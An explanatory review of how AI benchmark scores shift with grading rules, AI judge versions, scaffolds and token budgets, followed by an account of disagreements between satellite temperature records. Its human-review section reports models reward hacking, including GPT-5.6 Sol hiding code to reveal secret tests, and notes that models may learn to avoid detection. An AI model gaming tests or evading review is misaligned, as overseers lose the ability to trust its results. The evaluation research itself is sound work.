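Masters and colleagues found that the rule for scoring missing solutions changed the gap between two public SWE-bench Verified submissions that used the same version of GPT-4o. The SWE-agent scaffold had submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and the Agentless scaffold had submitted none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing solutions counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded. Missing solutions should count as failures if the agent gave up, but not if its server crashed, because then the agent was not really tested.

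Readers usually can't tell how many runs failed. In an audit of 50 widely used code repositories, Masters and colleagues found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. Of the 51 entries (one repository appears twice), 11 included failures in the score, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 9 logged them elsewhere.

AI judges can also fail to return a readable score. When this happens, OpenAI's Evals package can assign the lowest possible score, while FastChat, the package behind the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, leaves the answer out of the average.

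### How far do scores move when only the grading changes?

Masters and colleagues also graded stored outputs from public archives under more than one existing rule. The outputs stayed the same, so any change in score came from the grading.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | How the code ran and checked the programs | 0.6 |
| GPQA | How the code extracted the answer | 1.0 |
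| BrowseComp | Text-matching rule or AI judge | 4.2 |
| tau-bench | Final database state or sequence of actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

The choice of grader mattered little for short answers but a great deal for agents. On tau-bench, one grader checks whether the agent left the customer database in the right state, while others compare its actions with a reference list. An agent that reaches the right state through different actions passes the first check but can fail the others. Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher depended on the grader.

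The MLE-Bench gap is the largest but the easiest to explain, because its two figures measure different things. The benchmark enters agents in past machine learning competitions, where 34.2% of submissions beat the median human entry and 13.3% would have won gold. The researchers chose archives that at least two public rules could grade, so the table doesn't show how common such gaps are.

### Errors in the scoring code

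Some score differences come from mistakes in the grading code. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 bug reports, feature requests and questions from 57 open-source harnesses. About 8% concerned algorithmic errors, in which the code runs normally but computes the wrong result. Of these, 43.3% (roughly 590 reports) arose in scoring individual answers, and another 11.0% in combining the scores.

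An AI model did most of the classification, although it agreed well with people on a sample. The figures count all reports equally, regardless of severity. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed, which is a serious gap because a wrong score usually looks like any other score.

The EleutherAI harness's code for the bias test BBQ assumed that the answers meaning "unknown" were always at the same positions in a list. On a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without any error message.

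Another error was in a Hugging Face tool that compares the area a model marks in an image with the correct area. The tool should have divided the overlap by the total area marked by either the model or the answer key, but it divided by the answer key's area alone. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and the model marks 200, including all of the object. The correct score is 50%, but the faulty formula gives 100%, so models can score higher by marking too much.

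Users found some of these errors only by comparing scores with an outside source. For example, the EleutherAI harness gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect scores on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark. A user noticed the bug after checking the scores against published results.

Zhao and colleagues also found that only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) could estimate the uncertainty of a score. Without an error bar, a user who sees an odd score can't easily rule out chance before searching the code for a scoring bug, though an error bar would not reveal the bug itself.

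### What happens when the AI judge changes?

An AI judge is a model, so new versions replace it. Researchers can measure how much this changes scores by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judge.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, drawn from machine learning papers, with the same instructions. Automated research systems use such scores to pick the best ideas, so Zhang and Yang also measured how much of the top 30% changed. The second column below is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

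| Judge | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% | Part of that change beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because a judge's scores also change when it grades the same proposals twice. Most of the 59% for Mistral is noise of this kind. The new version had the largest effect for Gemma, even though its average score barely moved. The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. It was also better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so even an improved judge can make new scores incomparable with old ones.

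The new Mistral version had a different problem. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments still addressed the details of each proposal, so someone reading only the comments could easily have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores. The same version did not have this problem when scoring code reviews, so a judge can pass a check on one kind of task and fail on another.

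Scores from commercial judges also shift between versions. GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, and the two versions put 33% of them on opposite sides of the cut-off. A correction based on 48 test proposals reduced this to 19%. The newer judge was harsher here, as developers often expect, but this was not true for Qwen.

Zhang and Yang recommend collecting about 200 trial scores before adopting a new judge. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, a correction may be enough. If the order has changed, the evaluator should regrade the old answers or keep the old judge. If nearly every answer gets the same score, the evaluator should not use the new judge. They set the test's thresholds after seeing much of their data, and have since tried it on only two more pairs of judges.

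Results appear to vary less when researchers measure a judge's accuracy against human verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers. Successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model differed by at most 2.2 points on any dataset of paired answers, and none of the differences was significant.

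However, two judges that each get 85% of the comparisons right can disagree on up to 30% of them if they make their mistakes on different comparisons. Changing the judge could therefore move some models up and others down even if the new judge is just as accurate.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can also change its verdict, though it should not matter. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order, the newest MiniMax judge changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that most of the judges it tested changed their verdicts more often on a harder benchmark, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often. Asking the same judge several times helps little. Taking the majority of five verdicts improved the smallest Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it mostly repeated the same mistakes.

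A judge's instructions also affect its scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a change of judge either by switching to a smaller model or by giving the same model a new prompt that tells it to choose the lower score whenever it is undecided between two. An evaluator who records only the judge's name would miss the change of prompt.

### What can regrading repair?

When a company withdraws a model from its API, any benchmark that used that model as its judge needs a replacement. The new judge then scores new models, while older models keep their scores from the old judge.

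Suppose the old judge gave model A 60% and the new judge gives model B 66%. If the new judge would have given model A 65%, only 1 point of the 6-point gap comes from the models, and the other 5 come from the change of judge. Readers can't work out this split from the two published scores alone.

If the evaluator kept model A's answers, the new judge can grade them without anyone rerunning model A, even if its developer has withdrawn it too. Regrading saved answers can also correct scores affected by a faulty formula, an overly strict text-matching rule or an inconsistent way of counting missing answers.

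Regrading can't show how the retired judge would have scored model B, so the old scores remain comparable only with each other. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

Regrading also can't undo anything that happened before the answer reached the grader. If a time limit stopped an agent halfway, the stored output is still incomplete. Regrading works only if the evaluator stored everything the grader needs. A judge that needs to read the reasoning can't grade a file that contains only the letters A to D, and nobody can check the final state of a database that the evaluator has deleted.

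### Human review and the time horizon of GPT-5.4

An answer can pass every automatic check without solving the task. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the task or the grader to get credit for work it has not done. Human reviewers who read the record of a run can disallow such successes.

According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After human review, METR disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

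METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a review process in which AI models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then check the flagged runs and decide on any new scores. The review can miss hacks, and an unflagged hack still counts as a success.

Both GPT-5.4 figures describe the same runs. The 13-hour figure estimates how long a task the model can get credit for half the time, by whatever means, while the 6-hour figure estimates how long a task it can complete by the intended means. The 6-hour figure is more useful for judging what work the model can do. The gap between the two helps people who rely on automatic checks decide how far to trust them.

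An evaluator who disallows a success must still decide how to count the run. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 20 are hacks and 30 are failures. Its success rate is 50% if the hacks count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Counting hacks as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them is probably too generous, because models are likely to cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

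METR (2026) published all three versions for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its simple ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
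| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and it regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting its cheating as success would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6, but a fair comparison would apply the same rule to every model.

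Human graders also disagree about which answers are right. In the datasets that Yang and colleagues used, agreement between human graders was 0.92 on a set of general questions and 0.56 on a set of technical ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who disqualify successes for reward hacking report which ones they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. Readers who would have disqualified different ones can then estimate how the result would change.

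The choice of rule may soon matter less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, the three ways of counting would give similar results for these models. But METR warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Reviewers would then be counting hacks as honest successes.

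## Should every model be tested in the same setup or in its best one?

Evaluators can compare models in one shared setup or give each model the setup that suits it best. In a shared setup, a difference between scores comes from the models, chance, or how well each model fits the setup. But a shared setup can understate the ability of a model that needs a tool, or a way of handling long histories, that the setup lacks. A tailored setup gives a better picture of what a model can do, but the score then also reflects the engineering around the model. Tailoring also tempts evaluators to keep adjusting the setup to raise the score on that particular test.

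### The case for a common standard

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (2026) that comparisons of models as agents should hold everything around the models fixed. Under their proposal, each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools, and companies could still build their products however they liked.

Their main analogy is the wind tunnel. To compare two wings, engineers keep the air's density, temperature and speed constant instead of fitting each wing to a different aircraft. In agent tests, even tiny differences in the software around the model can affect the result. If a model's tool request contains a stray comma, a strict scaffold records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the request and continues.

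The standard would have numbered versions. Every score would carry its version number, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, runs every model through the same code, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It doesn't use products such as Claude Code because nobody can reproduce a score once a new release has changed the product.

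### A shared setup can favour one model

Zhu and colleagues hold that a standard needs only to fix its choices and apply them identically. That would be enough if every scaffold helped or hindered all models equally. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that scaffolds do not. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two best-known models solved the following numbers:

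| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be due to chance, but its 19-task deficit in Pi is more than three standard errors, which chance can't easily explain. An evaluator who used only Pi would have reported a clear win for GPT-6 Astra, while one who used only OpenHands would have reported a rough tie.

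One likely reason is that Pi sets no default time limit on commands. On two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi hung on their final command. GPT-6 Astra does well in Pi partly because it sets its own limits on most commands.

Another model, Kimi K3, ran into a different rule, which is that OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept requesting a file edit without including the new text. In one task, Kimi had finished its design but sent the faulty request four times and was stopped before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Kimi made the faulty request, but the scaffold determined whether that mistake made it fail the whole task.

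Evaluators can at least look for a shared scaffold that works reasonably well for most models. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how close each model came to its own best result with each of four scaffolds. OpenCode did best overall, although the rankings varied between models and benchmarks. The overall ranking rests on three models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so OpenCode may suit those companies' models less well.

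### Finding a model's best setup

The developer's own product isn't always the best choice for a tailored test. In the study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on the third. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score, though it trailed by at most 5 points, a gap that could be due to chance. For four of the five models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another.

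Evaluators therefore have to try several setups, and reporting only the highest score inflates the result. Suppose ten setups are equally good, and a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks in any of them. The highest of the ten scores will be about 67% on average through luck alone. Evaluators can avoid this inflation by choosing the setup on one group of tasks and reporting the score on another.

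Developers have more time and money for this search than outsiders do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that developers' scores on software tasks consistently exceed the best open-source results. For Claude and Gemini models, it reports an advantage of 2–4%, which it attributes to the developers' prompts, extra computing and methods for choosing among candidate answers. Some of that advantage would carry over to new tasks, but some may come from tuning on the benchmark.

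### Disclosing the setup and matching it to the claim

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) accepts two designs for comparing models rather than calling for a single standard across the field. An evaluator can run every model in one fully described scaffold, in which case the ranking holds only for that scaffold. Or the evaluator can test at least two models in at least two scaffolds and report how often the ranking changes. Testing Claude and GPT in both OpenHands and Pi, for example, would show that the gap between them depends on the scaffold.

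Disclosure alone achieves less, because readers learn that two setups differed but not how much the score would have changed in the other setup. Zhang and colleagues also concede that disclosure may not stop someone from deliberately choosing a scaffold that favors their model.

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, published in May 2026, makes the choice depend on the claim that the result is meant to support:

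- To claim that a model can do something, evaluators should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- To claim that one model outperforms another, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared scaffold or a small set of scaffolds chosen in advance.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks in a scaffold that used compaction, a method of preserving relevant context as a run gets longer. A test without compaction could still compare models under equal conditions, but it would understate what GPT-5.5 can do. If each model has its own optimised setup, the report should call the result a comparison of systems.

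This rule resolves much of the dispute, because the two sides are mostly answering different questions. It also works in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI wants evaluators to run its models at least once in its own Codex, and suggests Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. Testing OpenAI's models in Codex is reasonable, since many people use them there. Using Codex to compare all models is harder to defend. Zhu and colleagues point out that companies build such products around their own models, so a rival's score partly measures how well that rival works in a scaffold designed for another model. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but that doesn't remove the advantage.

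### The budget is part of the setup

Evaluators limit how many tokens, steps, hours or dollars an agent may spend on each task. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a score published without this limit measures the budget as much as the model.

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on multi-step attacks against two simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even the 100-million-token results are lower bounds on what the models can do.

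Not every benchmark responds like this. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
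| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as solved if any of up to 999 submitted answers was right. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who can't recognise the right answer among many would gain less.

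A fixed token budget also distorts the measured rate of progress. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of a higher limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. Forecasters who fix the budget to keep results comparable may underestimate how fast models are improving.

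AISI recommends publishing a curve of scores against token budget instead of a single score. Evaluators can draw most of the curve from one set of large-budget runs by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first reached the right answer. This method may understate scores at small budgets, though, because a model told that it has few tokens can work faster or submit an early guess.

Equal token budgets don't mean equal costs either. In the study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower. Evaluators who want to show what a result would cost a buyer need to report the dollar cost as well.

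### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the two FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3 mentioned in section 1. Almost everything about the two tests differed:

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | over 25% | about 10% |
| Model | unreleased preview | released o3 |
| Problems | probably 180 | 290 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's, with Python |
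| Budget | unknown, probably higher | about 100,000 tokens per problem |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a more powerful scaffold, more compute and a different set of problems as possible explanations. Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test, so it could not say how much each contributed.

The change in problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the later set included all 180 earlier problems, a model that solved 45 of them (25%) and none of the 110 new ones would still have scored 15.5%, about three standard errors above Epoch AI's result.

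The token budget may have mattered more. Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 to 1 million tokens in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. McFadyen and colleagues found gains above 1 million tokens, which suggests that 100,000 was restrictive, although they tested different models.

The change of model may have mattered too. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou as saying the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 also did much worse than the preview on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. But ARC Prize had run the preview with nearly the maximum computing power, so those results don't isolate the effect of the model change either.

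A large gap can arise even without a publicised preview. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32% for o3-mini with Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI again suggested differences in scaffold, compute and problem set as possible causes.

Some readers suspected that OpenAI had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to their solutions, except for a holdout set. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

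#### Would two scores have settled it?

Suppose Epoch AI had also tested the released o3 in the best setup it could find, and the model had scored 18% on the same 290 problems. Readers would then have known that the setup accounted for 8 of the 15 points. The other 7 could still have come from the change of model, the change of problems or OpenAI's access to the solutions.

OpenAI had already published something close to two scores. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that the December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The higher figure still became the headline, and the released model seemed to fall short of it. The match may be partly a coincidence, since both the model and the problems had changed.

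A later announcement suggests that OpenAI's own figure for o3 had fallen. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* reported that the new agent scored 27.4% on FrontierMath, beating both previous models, apparently o3 and o4-mini, "by a wide margin". If o3's figure were still 25%, the lead would be only about two points, which is unlikely to be described as a wide margin.

Results for each problem would have done more to separate the causes. Epoch AI could have calculated o3's score on only the earlier problems that remained in its set, without rerunning anything. OpenAI could then have run the released o3 on those same problems in its December setup. Comparing that score with Epoch AI's would have shown the effect of the setup, and comparing it with the preview's score on those problems would have shown the effect of changing the model, apart from chance. Epoch AI would still have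 needed the holdout problems to find out whether access to the solutions had helped.

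## Why did satellite temperature records from the same instruments disagree?

OpenAI and Epoch AI tested different versions of o3 on different problems in different setups, so their scores could have differed for many reasons. The teams that built satellite temperature records started from the same raw measurements and still got different rates of warming.

Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) published the first of these records in 1990. According to *Tropospheric temperature trends* (Thorne, Lanzante and colleagues, 2011), the 1990 paper's two main claims were that satellites could measure global temperature accurately over long periods and that the data for 1979 to 1988 showed no obvious trend. Surface thermometers showed rapid warming over the same years, and climate models predicted that the troposphere (the lowest 8 to 12 kilometres of the atmosphere)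 would warm too. If Spencer and Christy were right, either the thermometers or the models had a serious problem.

Others read the data differently. Ten years was too short for firm conclusions, according to a comment in the journal *Science*. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared satellite, balloon and surface data for the same decade and found "excellent agreement", because the records rose and fell together. But records can do that and still have different long-term trends.

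Until 2003, UAH had the only regularly updated record. Then Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a company in California, reprocessed the raw data from scratch. *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record* (Mears, Schabel and Wentz, 2003) reported that the middle of the troposphere had warmed by 0.097 degrees Celsius per decade between 1979 and 2001. UAH's figure for the same layer and period was 0.009.

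### What the instrument measures

Oxygen in the air gives off microwaves, and warmer oxygen gives off more. A Microwave Sounding Unit measures this radiation from orbit at four frequencies, or channels. Each channel picks up radiation from a deep layer of air, so a reading is a weighted average over that layer rather than the temperature at a particular height. Channel 2, which is behind most of the disputes, receives its strongest signal from 4 to 7 kilometres up. About 80% of its signal comes from the troposphere, and the rest from the ground and the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere.

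The teams turn these readings into several different records:

- The mid-troposphere record uses the channel 2 views that point almost straight down.
- The lower-troposphere record combines channel 2 views at different angles to remove most of the stratosphere's signal.
- The lower-stratosphere record uses channel 4, which covers roughly 15 to 35 kilometres.
- The full-troposphere record combines channels 2 and 4.

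The layers warm or cool at different rates, so a trend from one record can't be checked directly against a trend from another.

### How short-lived satellites become one record

Nine satellites carried the original instrument, from TIROS-N in late 1978 to NOAA-14, and an improved version began flying in 1998. Mears and colleagues found that readings from pairs of satellites flying at the same time differed by 0.13 to 1.14 degrees, while the trend they were looking for was about 0.1 degrees per decade.

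A team removes these differences by comparing data from periods when two satellites observed the Earth at the same time. If one satellite reads 0.6 degrees warmer than the other throughout the overlap, the team subtracts 0.6 degrees from the warmer satellite's data. RSS compared satellites in about 1,200 overlapping five-day periods and solved for all the corrections at once.

A small error in one of these joins can produce a large error in the trend. Suppose a record of length *L* has a single join halfway through, and everything after it is too warm by *s* degrees. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is the covariance of time and temperature divided by the variance of time. The error therefore adds

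$$\text{slope} = \frac{sL/8}{L^2/12} = 1.5\,\frac{s}{L}$$

An error of 0.1 degrees at a join in the middle of a two-decade record adds 1.5 × 0.1 / 2, or 0.075 degrees per decade, to the trend. That is more than three quarters of the warming that RSS reported. For a join a fraction *f* of the way through the record, the 1.5 becomes 6*f*(1 − *f*), so errors near either end matter much less.

The weakest join was between NOAA-9 and NOAA-10, in the winter of 1986–87. It was the only link between the first five satellites and the last four, and its two satellites overlapped for just 19 five-day periods, compared with 311 for NOAA-11 and NOAA-12. The join came about 35% of the way through a 23-year record, so the formula gives a trend error of 0.59 degrees per decade for each degree of error in the join. Mears and colleagues got 0.62 from simulations.

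But they estimated the random error in this join at only 0.018 degrees, which adds an uncertainty of about 0.011 degrees per decade to the trend. That was more than twice the contribution of any other join but far too little to explain a gap of nearly 0.09 with UAH. Over the years, researchers traced much of the disagreement to four faults, some in the satellites and some in the corrections for them.

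### Orbital decay

Friction with the thin upper atmosphere slowly lowers a satellite's orbit, especially when the Sun is active. Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of RSS showed in 1998 that this had put a false cooling into UAH's lower-troposphere record. UAH calculated that record as

$$T_{\text{lower}} = 4\,T_{\text{inner}} - 3\,T_{\text{outer}}$$

where the inner views point nearly straight down and the outer views point towards the edges of the scan. The outer views look through more air and so receive more of their signal from high up. Subtracting them shifts the result towards the ground.

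As a satellite sinks, its outer views meet the Earth at a less slanted angle, so they pass through less air and pick up radiation from lower, warmer levels. The inner views hardly change. If this raises the outer reading by 0.01 degrees, the formula produces a false cooling of 0.03 degrees.

Mears and colleagues estimate the effect on the global trend at about 0.12 degrees per decade, while *Reconciling tropospheric temperature trends from the microwave sounding unit* (Po-Chedley, 2012) gives 0.07 to 0.10. Even the lowest estimate is large compared with the trends in dispute.

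UAH's published trend rose much less than that, because UAH also made other corrections that cancelled most of the increase. One was for changes in the time of day when the satellites took measurements. According to RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005), a post on a climate scientists' blog, Mears and Wentz later traced UAH's next major error to this 1998 revision. Someone who saw only the total change could not have known that it combined a large correct adjustment with a large faulty one.

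### Drift in the time of day

Each satellite is meant to cross the equator at the same two local times every day, once heading north and 12 hours later heading south, but the crossing times drift. NOAA-11's northward crossing moved from 3 pm in 1991 to 7.30 pm in 1995. Land is cooler in the evening than in mid-afternoon, so the satellite recorded a cooling that had nothing to do with the climate. Averaging the two daily passes removes much of this effect but not all of it.

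The correction raised RSS's mid-troposphere trend over land from 0.023 to 0.087 degrees per decade. Over the oceans, where day and night temperatures differ little, it raised the trend only from 0.091 to 0.098.

UAH worked out the daily temperature cycle from the satellites' own data. The instrument scans from side to side, so when the satellite is heading north, the views to its right cover places where the local time is up to 35 minutes later than directly below, and the views to its left cover places where the local time is earlier. The temperature difference between the two sides should show how fast the temperature changes with the time of day.

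Mears and Wentz's *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements* explains why this fails for the lower-troposphere record. Suppose the ground and all the air above it warm by 1 degree an hour. The inner views on the left are about 14 minutes behind the point directly below, so they read 0.23 degrees cooler, and the outer views are about 30 minutes behind and read 0.51 degrees cooler. The left side should therefore be about a third of a degree cooler overall. But UAH's formula subtracts the outer views, which gives 4 × (−0.23) − 3 × (−0.51) = +0.61, a warming instead of a cooling. If only the ground warms, the method gets the direction right but finds only a third of the change. Mears and Wentz expected most places to fall between these two cases.

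UAH's correction for NOAA-11 fitted this explanation. In the tropics, it had the opposite sign to UAH's correction for the mid-troposphere, even though most of the daily cycle starts near the ground and should affect both records in the same direction. According to *Et Tu LT?* (Gavin, 2005), Qiang Fu and Celeste Johanson had singled out this satellite and this correction earlier in 2005 but could not say exactly what was wrong. Christy and Spencer had given Mears and Wentz the numerical values of the correction.

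UAH accepted the finding. Christy (2007) confirms that version 5.2 of the record corrects it. Mears and Wentz give the lower-troposphere trends before and after, in degrees per decade:

| Region | UAH before | UAH after | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globe | 0.087 | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Tropics (20°S to 20°N) | −0.015 | 0.051 | 0.153 |

Later accounts disagree about how much the correction mattered. Thorne and colleagues write that it changed global trends little overall. It raised UAH's trend by only 0.038 degrees per decade, but that was a 44% increase and closed just over a third of the gap with RSS. In the tropics, it turned a slight cooling into warming.

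Christy and Spencer argued in a letter to *Science* that the new global trend lay within the ±0.05 margin they had given for the old one. RealClimate first dismissed that margin as the error from fitting a straight line, then accepted a reader's correction that UAH meant it to cover uncertainty in how the record was built. Christy and Spencer were therefore right about the margin, but it is a weak defence because a margin of error is meant to cover errors that have not yet been found.

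They also pointed out that American balloon data agreed with the corrected record. Steven Sherwood and John Lanzante replied that UAH had claimed the same agreement for the uncorrected record. If both versions agree with the balloon data, the comparison is too insensitive to detect the error. One possible reason is that many of the balloons flew at high latitudes, while the error was mainly in the tropics.

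RSS took the daily temperature cycle from a climate model. The model supplied only the differences between times of day, not a long-term trend, so using RSS's record to test climate models is less circular than it looks. Mears and colleagues also compared the modelled differences between northward and southward passes with the observed ones, and found correlations generally above 0.8. A more serious objection is that RSS's tropical record jumps upwards relative to UAH's around 1992, when NOAA-12 enters the record. Several comparisons with balloon data suggested that RSS had corrected NOAA-11 too strongly. Thorne and colleagues caution that these studies mostly used balloon data that probably still contained a false cooling, which would make RSS look too warm.

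### The cooling stratosphere

Between 10% and 15% of the signal in the mid-troposphere record comes from the stratosphere, which has been cooling faster than the troposphere has been warming. Even if perfectly calibrated, the record would therefore understate how much the troposphere has warmed.

In 2004 Fu and colleagues removed this contamination by subtracting a small part of the lower-stratosphere record. In the global average,

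$$T_{\text{full}} = 1.15\,T_{\text{mid}} - 0.15\,T_{\text{strat}}$$

Po-Chedley gives the global trends for 1979 to 2011 in degrees per decade. STAR, a research centre of the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, released its own record in 2006.

| Team | Mid-troposphere | Lower stratosphere | Full troposphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAH | 0.048 | −0.382 | 0.113 |
| RSS | 0.083 | −0.302 | 0.141 |
| STAR | 0.130 | −0.322 | 0.197 |

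For UAH, 1.15 × 0.048 + 0.15 × 0.382 is about 0.113, more than double the original trend. The subtraction helps explain why satellites seemed to show so little warming compared with ground thermometers, but it does little to reconcile the satellite teams' results. It narrows the gap between UAH and RSS from 0.035 to 0.028 and widens the gap between RSS and STAR from 0.047 to 0.056.

UAH and others objected that the lower-stratosphere record doesn't weight heights in quite the same way as the contamination, so the formula subtracts too much at some heights and too little at others. These errors cancel only if the stratosphere cools by similar amounts at different heights. But when applied to UAH's own data, Fu's method showed warming in the full troposphere, while UAH's lower-troposphere record showed cooling. This suggested that the lower-troposphere record still contained an error. Researchers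 found the mistake in the time-of-day correction the following year.

### The calibration of NOAA-9

To convert its readings into temperatures, the instrument looks at two references, cold space and a warm plate with thermometers in it. Around 2000, UAH discovered that two satellites could view the same Earth and disagree in a pattern that followed the temperatures of their own plates. Christy and colleagues described the effect with an equation that RSS and STAR also adopted:

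$$T_{\text{measured}} = T_{\text{true}} + A + \alpha\,T_{\text{plate}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is the satellite's constant offset, *T*<sub>plate</sub> is how far the plate is from its average temperature, and *ε* is the remaining error. The factor *α* is the amount of false warming for each degree the plate warms. Each team chooses the factors that make overlapping satellites agree as closely as possible.

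UAH and RSS got similar factors for most satellites but not for NOAA-9. By 2012, UAH was using 0.099 for NOAA-9, RSS 0.040 and STAR 0.025. The plate on NOAA-9 warmed by about 2.5 degrees from January 1985 to February 1987, so by the end of that period UAH was subtracting about 0.15 degrees more than RSS. Because NOAA-9 links the early satellites to the later ones, that difference carried over into all the later data.

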